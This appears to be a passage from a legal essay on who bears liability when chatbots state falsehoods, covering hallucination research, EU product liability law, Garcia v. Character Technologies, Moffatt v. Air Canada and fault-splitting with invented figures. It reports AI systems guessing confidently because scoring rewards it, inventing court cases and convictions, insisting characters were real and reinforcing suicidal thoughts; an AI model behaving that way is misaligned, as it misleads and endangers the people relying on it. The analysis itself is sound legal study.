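These percentages leave out the questions a model gets right, so they are not error rates. Suppose one model answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly and guesses on half of the rest, giving 50 wrong answers. Another answers 400 correctly and guesses on a tenth of the rest, giving 60 wrong answers. The second model has a much lower guessing rate, but it misleads people more often and helps them less.

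The measure also doesn't penalise excessive caution, so a model that declined every question would have a guessing rate of zero. It counts a wrong date the same as a wrong answer about a load-bearing wall.

Still, the figures make it hard to argue that frequent guessing is inherent in language models. Companies were selling all four models within weeks of each other, and the ones with low rates weren't obscure or weak products. That is good evidence that a developer can build a capable model that seldom guesses. To prove a design defect, the injured customer would also have to show that the alternative design would probably have prevented the answer about the wall without losing too many good answers. Guessing rates alone can't establish this, because two models from different companies differ in so many other ways.

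A comparison within one company is more informative. In September 2025, OpenAI published research on hallucination that compared two of its small models on short factual questions. The older o4-mini was right 24% of the time, wrong 75% of the time and almost never declined to answer. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini was right 22% of the time, wrong 26% of the time and declined to answer the other 52%. The newer model was right two percentage points less often but made about a third as many errors. Both models are now old, and the questions were deliberately hard, but a court could use a comparison like this to weigh the safer design's benefits against its drawbacks.

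### Why models guess

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces much of the guessing to how developers score their models. Most tests award one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model has a probability *p* of being right, guessing scores *p* points on average and declining to answer scores none. A developer that trains and selects models for high scores will therefore end up with models that guess.

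Kalai and colleagues suggest deducting points for wrong answers and stating the penalty in the test's instructions. If a wrong answer costs *k* points, a guess earns on average:

p − k(1 − p)

This is positive only when p > k/(1 + k), so with a penalty of nine points, a model should answer only if it is more than 90% likely to be right. They want the standard tests to adopt this scoring, since adding a few special hallucination tests would leave the main incentive in place.

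They also deny that hallucination is inevitable for a finished product, though they expect some errors after the first stage of training. A system that answered a fixed list of questions from a database, did sums with a calculator and otherwise replied "I don't know" would never hallucinate. It would be a poor general assistant but a reasonable design for a directory of tradespeople.

If they are right, a model's tendency to guess results partly from a choice about what to reward, and the risk-utility test examines that kind of choice. A developer might reply that users prefer confident models and that a cautious one would fall behind in the rankings. A court should count the useful answers that users would lose with a cautious model, but a lower place in a ranking that rewards guessing is a weak reason to keep a dangerous design.

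### The European directive

The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) replaces rules from 1985. Member states must put it into national law by 9 December 2026, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. The new rules cover products that companies place on the market after that date. They can also cover an older chatbot if its maker later modifies it substantially, including through a software update.

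The directive classes software, including AI systems, as a product, whether it runs on the customer's own device or over the internet. But its preamble says that information is not a product, so the rules don't apply to the content of e-books or media files. The chatbot's answer about the wall could count as either software or information. A company could cite a 2021 decision of the EU's Court of Justice about an Austrian newspaper, which had printed a health tip telling readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. The court held that the wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. The customer could reply that nobody wrote the chatbot's answer in advance and that the software produced it by running. The preamble supports her by referring to damage that software causes "through its execution". Her argument seems better,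 but courts will have to decide.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that "a person is entitled to expect", and the preamble explains that "a person" here means the public at large. Because the test concerns what people are entitled to expect, a bad reputation doesn't automatically lower the standard. The preamble also says that warnings can't make an otherwise defective product safe. But a product isn't defective solely because a better one exists, so the customer couldn't win just by pointing to a rival model with a lower guessing rate.

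The directive's preamble also covers the unpredictable learning machines that worried Matthias. A manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes. This liability doesn't imply that anyone deserves blame.

### Proving a defect in a system nobody can read

The customer normally has to prove the defect, her injury and the link between them. This could be very hard if nobody can say why the model produced the sentence. Under the directive, a court must presume that the product was defective if she shows one of the following:

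- The defendant failed to disclose relevant evidence that the court required it to disclose.
- The product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent this kind of harm.
- An obvious malfunction caused the damage in ordinary or foreseeable use. The preamble's example is a glass bottle that explodes.

A further presumption is designed for complicated technology. If the claimant faces excessive difficulty in proving the defect or the causal link, despite the evidence disclosed, she needs to show only that the defect or link is likely. The preamble names machine learning as a possible source of such difficulty, and she doesn't have to explain how the AI system works to use the rule. The opacity of models supports the argument for a responsibility gap, but here it weakens the company's position. The company may still rebut any of these presumptions, for instance with test results.

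A developer may also escape liability by proving that the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. The standard is the most advanced knowledge available, not what the company's staff knew. Member states can exclude this defence for some products. The defence would be of little use against a claim about hallucination, since researchers and developers have written about the problem for years. It doesn't cover a defect that people can discover but can't fully cure, so it wouldn't help a developer to argue that nobody knows how to eliminate hallucinations. The better argument is that the public isn't entitled to expect a model that never errs, so an occasional false answer doesn't show a defect.

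### Who the manufacturer is

Under the directive, a deployer can be liable as well as the developer. A manufacturer is anyone who develops a product, has someone else design or make it, or puts their own name on it so as to appear to be its manufacturer. The directory paid for a chatbot and offers it under its own name, so it is probably a manufacturer. The model is a component, and the developer is liable as the component's manufacturer if a defect in the model made the chatbot defective. The customer could then claim her whole loss from either company.

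A component maker has a defence if the defect comes from the design of the product around the component. Suppose the directory instructed the chatbot never to admit uncertainty, and the model would otherwise have told the customer to ask an engineer. The model's developer could blame the chatbot's design, and the directory alone would be liable. If the model guesses about load-bearing walls whatever its instructions are, the developer has no such defence. The model's defect is then a reason to add the developer as a defendant, but the directory remains liable because a manufacturer answers for defective components that it builds into its product.

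### Why the builder is left out

The directive covers only death and personal injury, damage to property, and loss of data. It excludes property and data used exclusively for professional purposes, along with some other cases. Under its preamble, pure economic loss, meaning financial loss without any injury or damage to property, should not trigger liability by itself. The builder's lost contract is a pure economic loss, and injury to reputation is not among the harms the directive covers.

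The builder could claim under the directive only for personal injury, which includes medically recognised damage to psychological health. If the accusation made him ill with depression, he could claim for that and for the income he lost because he couldn't work. He couldn't claim for the contract he lost because the customer believed the chatbot, since that loss didn't result from the illness. He would also have to claim as an individual, because companies have no right to compensation under the directive. The directive doesn't affect defamation and other national claims, so he could still bring those.

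In the United States, too, the obstacle is the kind of loss he suffered, not that he never used the chatbot. Florida, for example, extends strict liability to foreseeable bystanders, so if the ceiling had fallen on the customer's neighbour, the neighbour could have sued as well. Product liability therefore gives people physically injured by a chatbot their best claim against the developer, but it is close to useless for most people slandered by one.

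### A book about mushrooms

An injured American customer would also face the objection that an idea hurt her. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people relied on *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* to decide which wild mushrooms were safe to eat. Both became critically ill and needed liver transplants. They sued the American publisher, which had bought copies from a British company and had neither written nor edited the book.

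The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled for the publisher. It held that the ideas in a book are not a product, though the physical book may be one. The judges feared that strict liability for ideas could inhibit people "who wish to share thoughts and theories" and deprive the public of new ones. They also rejected the negligence claim, because a publisher has no duty to check its books for accuracy unless it takes that duty on.

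The Ninth Circuit accepted that aeronautical charts, which earlier courts had treated as products, are different. It compared them to a compass, a technical tool that people rely on for a result, and added that software that fails to yield the result for which it was designed might be another example.

A chatbot's purpose partly determines which of these it resembles. If the directory offers it as a tool for finding facts about builders and building work, a false answer resembles a faulty compass reading. If its purpose is only to produce plausible text, as companies sometimes suggest when they call the output probabilistic, then it did what its designers intended and the comparison with a compass fails. That defence would be hard to reconcile with most advertising for chatbots.

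The reasoning in *Winter* also applies less well to a chatbot than to a book. Nobody was trying to express the view that the customer's wall carried no load, so liability for that sentence can't discourage anyone from expressing a view they hold. But the judges were also concerned about readers. If developers become afraid to let models discuss mushrooms or walls at all, people lose true information along with the false, whether or not a person wrote the words.

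### Garcia v. Character Technologies

*Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025) is the best-known attempt to overcome this objection. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of talking to characters on Character.AI, an app that lets users chat with simulated people. Garcia sued Character Technologies, its founders and Google. In May 2025, Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, assumed for the moment that Garcia's allegations were true and refused to dismiss most of her claims.

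Judge Conway accepted that courts don't generally treat words and ideas as products, but noted that some treat apps as products when the complaint concerns their design. Garcia complained that the app didn't check users' ages, gave them no way to report problems or exclude indecent content, and made its characters imitate human mannerisms. Conway held that the app was a product for claims arising from such defects, but not for claims arising from the ideas or expressions within it.

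Goldman (2025), in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, calls this distinction illusory, because nobody can discuss an app's defects without discussing what the app does. He adds that design choices are themselves a form of expression. Hallucination is a hard case because the content of a sentence caused all of the customer's harm, yet her complaint would be that the model answers when it has no information. One way to draw the line is to check whether the proposed fix depends on the subject or opinion. Requiring the model to decline when it has no information about the house doesn't favour any opinion about walls, whereas demanding that a chatbot never express a particular view is much closer to a complaint about ideas.

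The ruling also covered Google, which Garcia alleged had built the original model, contributed technology to the app and helped to integrate it. The judge held that these allegations, if true, were enough to make Google liable as the maker of a component. It would not have been enough that Character Technologies used technology similar to Google's. Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* reports that Google denied making any part of the app. Goldman fears that, under this reasoning, anyone who supplies a model for another company's product could be strictly liable for the harm the product causes, and that developers would respond by refusing to supply models. The ruling is narrower than that, because it required either that the component itself be defective or that its maker take a substantial part in integrating it. An ordinary sale of access to a model, like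 the one to the directory, might meet only the first condition.

The model's lack of a mind was part of the alleged defect, because a design that encourages people to imagine understanding where there is none can be dangerous. Google employees had warned in 2021 that people might "ascribe too much meaning" to a model's text, because humans tend to assume that someone accountable intends what the words say. Garcia claimed that the designers had made this worse by giving the characters stutters, simulated typing and a habit of insisting that they were real.

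### Text that no one meant

The defendants mainly argued that the First Amendment's protection of free speech barred all the claims. Garcia replied that protected expression requires an intention to express something. The National Constitution Center's *Lawsuit analyzes First Amendment protection for AI chatbots in civil case* quotes her lawyers describing the chatbots as "machines without sentience or cognition". The company answered that the output was pure speech, which requires no proof of an intended message.

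Judge Conway agreed with the company that the test for an intended message belongs to cases about conduct, such as burning a flag. But she thought that even pure speech must express something, and that the defendants hadn't explained why "words strung together by an LLM" express anything. She drew on an opinion by Justice Amy Coney Barrett in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024). Barrett had wondered whether any human makes an expressive choice when a platform's owners instruct a language model to remove "hateful" posts and leave the model to determine which posts qualify. Conway was "not prepared" to hold at that stage of the case that the output was speech.

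On this argument, Aesthetify's excuse can hurt the company that uses it. If an American company avoids blame by saying that no human decision lay behind its chatbot's words, it gives the claimant a reason to argue that free speech protection doesn't apply, because the words are no person's expression. If the company instead claims the words as its own expression, it will be harder to deny in a defamation case that it made the statement. Goldman notes that Character Technologies avoided this choice by relying on its users' rights, and compares the tactic to using the passive voice.

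One weakness in this argument is that developers and deployers do make expressive choices, such as how a character should talk and which subjects it should avoid, even if they don't choose each sentence. Much as Himmelreich's commander answers for the risk and not for the particular bombing, a company might have some claim to the general character of what its chatbot writes without having meant any particular line. That claim would be strongest for a fictional character with an elaborate personality. It would be weaker for the directory, because a false statement about a wall does not seem to express anything.

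### The rights of listeners

The company's better reply relies on the right to *receive* speech, which doesn't depend on identifying a speaker. Courts have long recognized this right, and Conway allowed Character Technologies to assert it for its users, much as an earlier court let a beer seller defend its customers' rights. AEI's *Free speech or culpable conduct when role playing chatbots allegedly harm minors* reports the company's argument that a victory for Garcia would violate this right, partly because she wanted a court order that would fundamentally change the service.

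On this view, it doesn't matter whether the model understands anything. Readers can learn from a sentence, enjoy it or disagree with it whatever produced it, and a government that banned chatbots from discussing its policies would be interfering with what people may read. Goldman thinks strings of words are obviously speech. *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025), from the free-speech organisation FIRE, criticises Conway for overlooking other holders of First Amendment rights and the "inherent expressiveness" of language models. AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) also calls the ruling a mistake.

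They are probably right that a chatbot's output shouldn't lose all protection just because nobody meant it. But the case for protecting it for listeners' sake is weakest in disputes like these. The injured customer had no interest in being told falsely that her wall carried no load, and people reading about the builder had no interest in being told of an imaginary conviction. Even Goldman is uncomfortable celebrating a listener's right to receive words that allegedly contributed to the listener's death. The real concern is that other listeners might lose good answers if companies become too cautious. The risk-utility test can account for this by counting lost answers as a disadvantage of greater caution.

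Speech can still give rise to liability. Newspapers, for example, can be liable for libel. To protect free speech, the Supreme Court required proof of fault in defamation cases. If courts treated chatbot text as speech, even though no one meant it, and required fault for the physical harm it caused, a customer might have to prove negligence instead of relying on strict liability. The company's care and what its people knew could then matter.

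### Since Garcia

The case will not answer these questions because, as Mondaq's *How generative AI cos can navigate product liability claims* reports, it settled before the court reached the merits. Mondaq also says the ruling left open whether the chatbot was a product, while the Tech Justice Law Project, which supported Garcia's side, says the court found it to be one and denied its output free speech protection. The order itself lies between these readings. It treated the app as a product for claims about its design, and it declined to hold that the output was speech but left that question open.

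Courts remain divided on whether product liability applies to digital products. In March 2026 a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent for designing addictive features that harmed young users, but SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* notes that the court was unwilling to extend product liability to social media. The verdict suggests that claimants can sometimes hold a company liable for its design through negligence when strict liability is unavailable.

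Claims against OpenAI are increasing quickly. In February 2026, a California court coordinated twelve cases alleging that ChatGPT caused psychological harm by reinforcing delusions and endorsing suicidal thoughts, according to the National Law Review. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes separate suits that eight state attorneys general announced on 14 October. In three suits over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that ChatGPT can't be considered a product, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. A widow suing over the same attack replies that the First Amendment doesn't shield the company's conduct.

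Most of these cases concern chatbots that encouraged or assisted people, and few depend on a false statement of fact. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* reports one that does. A Florida pastor says that inaccurate medical advice from ChatGPT led him to delay treatment until he had a massive pulmonary embolism. Like the mushroom hunters in *Winter*, he blames a physical injury on false information. But OpenAI both developed the model and offered it to the public, so even if he won, the case wouldn't show what a deployer like the directory owes.

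## What deployers owe, and how the loss is divided with developers

A restaurant owner who knows that his fridge sometimes stops cooling has to check the food more often than an owner whose fridge is reliable. He can't excuse himself by pointing out that the fridge doesn't know when meat has gone off. In negligence law, a known weakness in a tool usually raises the care its user owes, and everyone who sells or buys chatbots now knows that they sometimes state falsehoods confidently. A company that knows this needs to take reasonable precautions even if it didn't train the model, though *Walters* showed that the knowledge alone isn't negligence.

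### A bereavement fare

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario in November 2022, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website the same day to book a flight. According to the site's chatbot, passengers who had already travelled could claim the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. This was wrong, and the chatbot's reply linked to a page that ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt bought two full-fare tickets and applied for a refund, which the airline refused. An employee later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

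In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Christopher Rivers of British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal treated the complaint as negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to prove that the airline owed a duty of care, that its statement was untrue or misleading and made negligently, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on it and lost money as a result.

The well-known phrase about the chatbot being a "separate legal entity" is Rivers's paraphrase. Air Canada had argued that it wasn't liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot, and hadn't explained why. Taken literally, this would also have excused the airline for whatever its human staff told passengers, so it had nothing to do with what the chatbot understood. Rivers called the argument remarkable. He held that the chatbot was just part of the website, and that it made no difference whether information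 came from a chatbot or a static page. He ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, including interest and fees. (Two slips in his arithmetic seem to have left Moffatt C$20 short.)

Lawyers around the world cite the decision, but it is a weak precedent. According to Lerners' *It Was My Chatbot Not Me*, the tribunal hears claims of up to C$5,000. Moffatt had no lawyer, and an employee represented the airline. Air Canada gave Rivers no information about how the chatbot worked, and McMillan's *A Word of Caution* points out that it may not have used AI at all. Rivers would have decided the same way about a mistyped web page, so his decision gives little guidance on how much care a language model requires. He also moved quickly from finding the answer wrong to finding the airline careless. Air Canada had offered no evidence of care, whereas OpenAI's evidence helped it win in Georgia. A directory that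 produced its test results and a record of corrections would be in a much better position than Air Canada was.

The decision helps the customer who knocked down her wall more than it helps the builder. Rivers based the airline's duty of care on its commercial relationship with a passenger, and the passenger had relied on the answer. The builder had no relationship with the directory and did not rely on its statements, so he has to use defamation law.

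### Court cases that did not exist

In *Ayinde, R (on the application of) v The London Borough of Haringey* (2025), England's High Court based a duty of care directly on the weaknesses of language models. The court was considering two sets of lawyers who had cited invented cases. In the *Ayinde* case itself, a barrister had cited five non-existent decisions in a homelessness claim. She denied using AI, and the judges didn't find that she had. They thought that either she had included the fake citations deliberately or her denial was untrue.

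In the other case, where the facts are clearer, a man suing Qatar National Bank for £89.4 million had researched the law with AI tools, and his solicitor put the results before the court unchecked. Of 45 citations, 18 were to cases that didn't exist. One of the fake decisions was attributed to the judge dealing with the application.

The judges quoted a warning from the solicitors' regulator that language models "do not have a concept of 'reality'". They described the risks as well known, and concluded that lawyers who still use AI for research have a duty to check its results against authoritative sources. They also said that a lawyer has the same responsibility for the work of a trainee. A trainee understands what a court judgment is, and the lawyer still has to check the work. The model's lack of understanding therefore doesn't create the duty, but knowing about it makes a failure to check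 harder to excuse.

Throughout, the judges considered the lawyers' state of mind, not the software's. A lawyer who puts false material before a court commits contempt only if he knows it is false or doesn't honestly believe it is true. The solicitor in the bank case clearly hadn't known, so the judges ruled out contempt and referred him to his regulator for what they called a lamentable failure to check.

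A deployer that buys in its model can learn from the law centre that had instructed the barrister. The centre had never routinely checked barristers' citations. When the council's solicitor wrote that he couldn't find the cases, the centre's chief executive let the barrister draft a dismissive reply. The judges referred the chief executive to the regulator too, so that it could examine how he had responded to the letter and whether he had made sure that such a junior barrister was competent for the work. By analogy, a directory may rely on a developer up to a point, but it has to choose the developer with some care and act when someone reports a falsehood.

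The analogy is limited because lawyers owe special duties to the court and can read a document before they file it. Nobody at the directory can read every answer before a customer does, so a program would have to compare the answers with the directory's records.

Telling the model not to answer unless it is sure would be cheaper. A tax tribunal had recommended this, but the High Court judges didn't think it materially reduced the risk. Their view now looks too pessimistic as a general claim about models, since some developers have trained theirs to decline far more often. Their doubt is still a sensible starting point for a deployer, because the instruction can only work if the model can detect when it is unsure, and the directory won't know whether it can until someone tests it.

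### Advertising expertise and disclaiming accuracy

Suppose the directory's home page promises expert answers about every builder in the area, while small print under the chatbot warns that answers may be wrong. The directory's operator would like to attract customers with the promise and still rely on the warning in court to avoid liability for wrong answers.

In a claim for negligent misrepresentation, the promise makes it more reasonable for the customer to rely on an answer, and the warning makes it less so. Rivers saw no reason why Air Canada's customers should have to check one part of its website against another, even though the chatbot's reply linked to the correct rule. A general warning helps the customer less than that link did. Air Canada also cited the terms of its contract with passengers, but lost on that point because it never produced them. A company with a clear clause properly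 included in its customer contract might do better.

The small print also shows that the company knew answers might be false, which makes the promise look worse. Under the EU's AI Act, a system's "intended purpose" includes the uses that its provider describes in "promotional or sales materials and statements" (European Commission, *Article 3*). A company that markets a chatbot for vetting builders would therefore struggle to claim that it meant the chatbot only as entertainment.

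General warnings have some value because they are true, and companies might stop giving them if courts treated every disclosed weakness as an admission of fault. It is better to treat a warning as one precaution among others and give it credit according to how much it helps. A specific warning, such as a statement that the chatbot has no access to court records, would earn the most credit, but it would also force the directory to tone down its advertising.

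The builder never saw either statement, so neither binds him. The promise makes things worse for him, because customers who expect expert answers are more likely to act on a false one.

### What a check is worth

In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand had to decide whether a company was careless to leave a barge unattended in New York harbour, where it broke loose and sank. He suggested comparing the burden of a precaution (B) with the probability of the harm (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L). Leaving out the precaution is negligent if:

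B < P × L

A precaution rarely prevents all of the harm, so only the part it would prevent should go on the right-hand side.

All the figures that follow are invented. The directory's chatbot answers 100,000 questions a month. One answer in a hundred is false, people act on a tenth of the false answers, and each time they do so someone loses $300 on average:

expected loss = 100,000 × 1% × 10% × $300 = $30,000 a month

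An automatic check would cost $5,000 a month and catch 80% of the false answers. It would save $24,000, so the directory owes it.

If the model could detect most of its own mistakes and withheld 90% of its false answers, the expected loss would fall to $3,000. The same check would then save only $2,400, which is less than it costs, so the directory would have no duty to run it. With these figures, the check stops being worthwhile once the model withholds more than about 79% of its false answers.

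A deployer therefore owes more when its model fails to understand, in the sense of not recognising its errors. Whether the model grasps the meaning of "fraud" doesn't affect the calculation. The directory could rely on the lower figure only if it had good grounds for it beforehand, such as tests of its own service. Even then, it might still owe cheaper precautions, because the $300 average covers both a customer who drove to a closed showroom and a builder who lost a large contract. Blocking questions about criminal records, for example, costs little and prevents some of the worst losses.

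### When the developer could have prevented it too

Suppose next that the developer supplies the original, less cautious model to 500 deployers just like the directory. The developer could halve the number of false answers for all of them by spending $1 million a month.

Because deployers ought to be checking, it is fairer to judge this fix by what it would add to their checks than by the $7.5 million a month it would save if none of them checked. A deployer that checks still loses $6,000 a month. The fix would halve that loss, saving $3,000 per deployer and $1.5 million altogether, so the developer owes it. The deployers still owe their checks, because with the fix in place each would lose $15,000 a month without checking, and a check costing $5,000 would save $12,000 of that.

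| Precautions taken (monthly totals for 500 deployers) | Remaining loss | Cost of precautions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $15.0m | $0 | $15.0m |
| Developer's fix only | $7.5m | $1.0m | $8.5m |
| Deployers' checks only | $3.0m | $2.5m | $5.5m |
| Both | $1.5m | $3.5m | $5.0m |

Neither company can defend itself here by saying that the other could have prevented the harm, though with other figures one of them could. If the fix cost $2 million, the developer wouldn't owe it as long as every deployer ran a check. That would change if the developer knew that enough of them didn't. The fix saves $15,000 for a deployer without a check, so once 42 of the 500 had none, the total savings across all 500 would justify the $2 million. People may generally assume that others will take reasonable care, but not when they have good reason to think otherwise, and a developer with hundreds of small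 customers can probably guess that a few dozen never test anything.

### Limits of the formula

Nobody knows most of the numbers in a real case. The directory could measure how often its chatbot is wrong, but customers seldom report that they acted on an answer, and a slandered builder may never find out. Hand later acknowledged that judges could hardly ever quantify his factors. American judges usually instruct juries on reasonable care without giving them a formula.

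The example also assumes that the check catches 80% of the errors left after the fix. If the fix removed mainly the obvious errors, the check might catch a much smaller share of the rest. Any good answers that customers lose because of a precaution should count against it, which is easy to forget after an accident.

A more basic objection is that the formula adds up everyone's gains and losses regardless of who gains and who loses. The directory and its customers benefit from the chatbot, while the builder only bears a risk. A business arguably owes more to a stranger in his position than it would if the people who benefited were also the ones harmed.

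Even if both companies take every precaution they owe, $1.5 million of harm a month remains. The people harmed bear that loss under negligence, but the companies would have to pay for it under strict liability.

### Dividing an award

Now suppose the directory never bought the check and the developer never made the fix. The builder sues both and wins $100,000. The court finds the directory 60% at fault and the developer 40% (these percentages are also invented).

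Under *several* liability, each company owes the builder only its own share, so he collects $60,000 from the directory and $40,000 from the developer. Under *joint and several* liability, he can collect the whole $100,000 from either company, which can then recover the other's share through a claim for *contribution*. As long as both companies can pay, each bears the same loss under either rule. If the developer has gone bankrupt, the builder loses $40,000 under several liability, but the directory has to cover that amount under joint and several liability. Some places mix the two rules. In most California negligence cases, defendants are jointly liable for economic losses such as a lost contract, but only severally liable for non-economic harm such as distress.

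Suppose also that the contract between the two companies limits what the developer can ever owe the directory to $10,000. The builder never signed it, so it doesn't reduce what he can collect, but it can change who finally bears the loss:

| Rule | Directory bears | Developer bears |
|---|---|---|
| Several liability, with or without the cap | $60,000 | $40,000 |
| Joint and several, no cap | $60,000 | $40,000 |
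| Joint and several, cap, builder collects from the directory | $90,000 | $10,000 |
| Joint and several, cap, builder collects from the developer | $60,000 | $40,000 |

With the cap, the outcome depends on whom the builder pursues. A developer can remove that uncertainty with an indemnity, in which the directory promises to reimburse the developer for anything it pays above $10,000. The directory would then bear $90,000 in all four rows, if it could pay.

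This assumes that both companies are liable to the builder. If a court decided that the developer hadn't published the accusation and owed the builder no duty of care, the directory would normally have no right to contribution and could recover money from the developer only under their contract.

### Suppliers' terms of use

Such contracts tend to favour the supplier. In its standard terms, a developer commonly disclaims accuracy, tells the customer to check the output before relying on it, and limits its own liability to roughly a year's fees. A small directory can rarely negotiate these terms.

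The law firm Baker Botts advises companies to review their indemnities and liability caps if they use another firm's AI, since California's AB 316 stops them from blaming the AI's autonomy even if they can see little of how the model works. It also recommends asking the supplier for documentation of how the system behaves, and keeping records of tests, monitoring and human oversight. Keeping records seems more realistic for a small company, because it can do so without the supplier's agreement.

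Developers can reasonably argue for liability caps because they sell access cheaply to customers whose products they never see, and they can't price the risk that one of those customers will let a chatbot discuss criminal records. But if a developer's share of a $100,000 loss is $40,000 and a cap cuts that to $10,000, the developer has less reason to make a fix that would be worth its cost. Courts in some countries can refuse to enforce an unreasonable limit in standard terms, but this helps only deployers that can afford to go to court.

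### Roles under the AI Act

European law assigns some duties regardless of what the companies agree between themselves. Under the AI Act, the directory is probably its chatbot's provider as well as its deployer, because it offers the chatbot under its own name. CMS's *General-purpose AI models* distinguishes the provider of a *system* from the provider of the *model* inside it, and the developer remains the model's provider. Under the threshold in the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the directory would take over that role only if it modified the model using more than a third of the computing power that went into the original training.

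The Act's heaviest duties fall on providers of high-risk systems. According to the European Commission's *Article 25*, a deployer becomes a provider if it puts its name on a high-risk system already on the market, substantially modifies such a system, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. A chatbot that answers customers' questions about builders doesn't appear to be high-risk, but it would become so if the directory began using it to screen job applicants for building firms.

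In that event the original provider would stop being the provider of that system, but it would have to help its successor. Under amendments from July 2026, this help includes supplying technical documentation, disclosing "known limitations and failure modes", and giving access for tests. The original provider can avoid this duty by clearly specifying, perhaps in a single sentence of its terms, that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one.

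Article 25 does not apply yet. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports that the Digital Omnibus amendments came into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the duties for high-risk systems. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 113*, the duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by other EU safety laws.

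Some lighter duties already apply. Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models have had to tell companies that build on them about the models' capabilities and limits, with an exception for some open-source models. Since August 2026, providers have had to ensure people know when they are talking to a chatbot. Providers and deployers must also support their staff's AI literacy, which includes awareness of the harm AI can do. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) softened this duty, which had required them to ensure a sufficient level of literacy. The directory's staff therefore have to learn something about the model's weaknesses, regardless of what the model understands.

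The AI Act gives the builder no right to compensation, but it would mainly help him as a source of evidence. If the developer's documentation warned that the model invents facts about private individuals, the directory could hardly claim that it had not been told.

### Liability by layer of intent

Nothing so far explains why a court should split the fault 60 to 40. Hilbert (2026), in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, offers a general method for dividing it. He starts from the fact that people choose every machine-learning system's goal before it learns anything. He sorts human decisions into five layers: choosing the goal, training the model, deploying it, prompting it, and watching for harm afterwards. Under his method, each party is responsible for its own decisions, and it bears more responsibility the closer its intention was to the particular output or the easier the harm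 was to foresee.

Hilbert compares a language model to a die. The maker of a die that can only land on six intends every six, whereas the maker of a fair die chooses only the odds. If five identical rolls in a row would cause damage, the second maker doesn't intend any particular run, but knows that there will be some. A clear warning might then shift responsibility to the person who rolls the die. (Hilbert puts the chance of such a run at 0.01%. Since any of the six numbers will do, it is really about 0.08%, and whoever writes the warning should get that right.)

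In the builder's case, the developer would be responsible for the model's tendency to guess. The directory would be responsible for letting the chatbot discuss named people, and for its own safeguards, warnings and misleading promises, all of which Hilbert assigns to the deployment layer. If the directory had told the chatbot never to admit uncertainty, its share of the loss would rise. The customer asked an ordinary question and would presumably not be responsible. As Hilbert points out, a court could decide all this without deciding whether the model "knows what it says".

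The method is sensible, but intention matters less than his title suggests. Nobody at any layer intended to accuse the builder, so each party's liability depends on what it knew or should have known, as in ordinary negligence. Grading people by how specific their intention was can also shift blame away from whoever could have prevented the most harm. A developer that rewards guessing has no particular builder in mind, yet in the invented example its fix was worth $1.5 million a month. The die is also a poor analogy for warnings, because a person who rolls it after reading the warning accepts the risk for himself, whereas the customer can't accept a risk on the builder's behalf.

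Hilbert doesn't say how to turn any of this into percentages, and he lists dividing fault along a supply chain as an unsolved problem. Where contributions can't be separated, he would apply joint and several liability. That seems right for a single false sentence produced by both the developer's model and the directory's instructions. He also suggests borrowing from American law on cleaning up polluted land, under which a polluter that wants to pay only part of the bill must prove how small its contribution was. The same rule would suit the builder, because the companies have the logs and contracts and he doesn't.

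Hilbert, who has testified as an expert in litigation over social media algorithms, thinks American courts are already converging on his principle, but the cases are less settled than that. He describes *Mobley v. Workday* (2024) as holding a company liable for AI it deployed to screen job applicants. In fact, the judge only allowed the claim to proceed, and Workday supplied the software to the employers who used it. The ruling suggests that a supplier may have to defend itself even when other companies use its product.

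### Should the developer bear everything?

Only the developer can retrain the model, and a single fix could protect the customers of 500 deployers. A large developer can also spread the cost of losses across its prices. These are good arguments for making the developer pay the whole loss.

If the developer paid for every loss, a deployer such as the directory would save nothing by spending $5,000 a month on a check. In the invented example, the total would rise from $5 million a month to $8.5 million if the deployers dropped their checks. If the deployers paid for every loss instead, the developer would drop the fix and the total would be $5.5 million. With different figures, making the deployers pay for everything could be the bigger mistake, but in either case the party that escapes liability loses a reason to take a worthwhile precaution.

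Contracts could solve part of this problem. A developer that had to pay for the whole loss could require its customers to run checks and charge more to those that didn't, though it would have to inspect 500 services to enforce the rule. If the deployers had to pay instead, they could pool their money to buy the fix. It would cost each of them $2,000 a month and save each $3,000, but each would prefer to let the other 499 pay for it. Competition between developers may help more, because some models guess far less often than others and a deployer can switch to one of them. So if the directory saved money by choosing a model known for guessing, it can't claim that it had no influence over the model's errors.

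The developer also doesn't decide what its model is for. One customer may use it to write birthday poems, where an invented fact does no harm, and another may use it to vet builders. Only the directory chose to let the model talk about the honesty of named people.

Europe's new ban on AI systems that produce sexual images of people without their consent comes closer to putting the burden on developers. Since 2 December 2026, a provider breaks the law if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result of its system and it has no reasonable safeguards against them. A deployer breaks it only by using a system to produce such images on purpose. But the provider is whoever offers the system, which could be a small company with an image app built on someone else's model, so even this rule doesn't move the whole burden to the company that trained the model.

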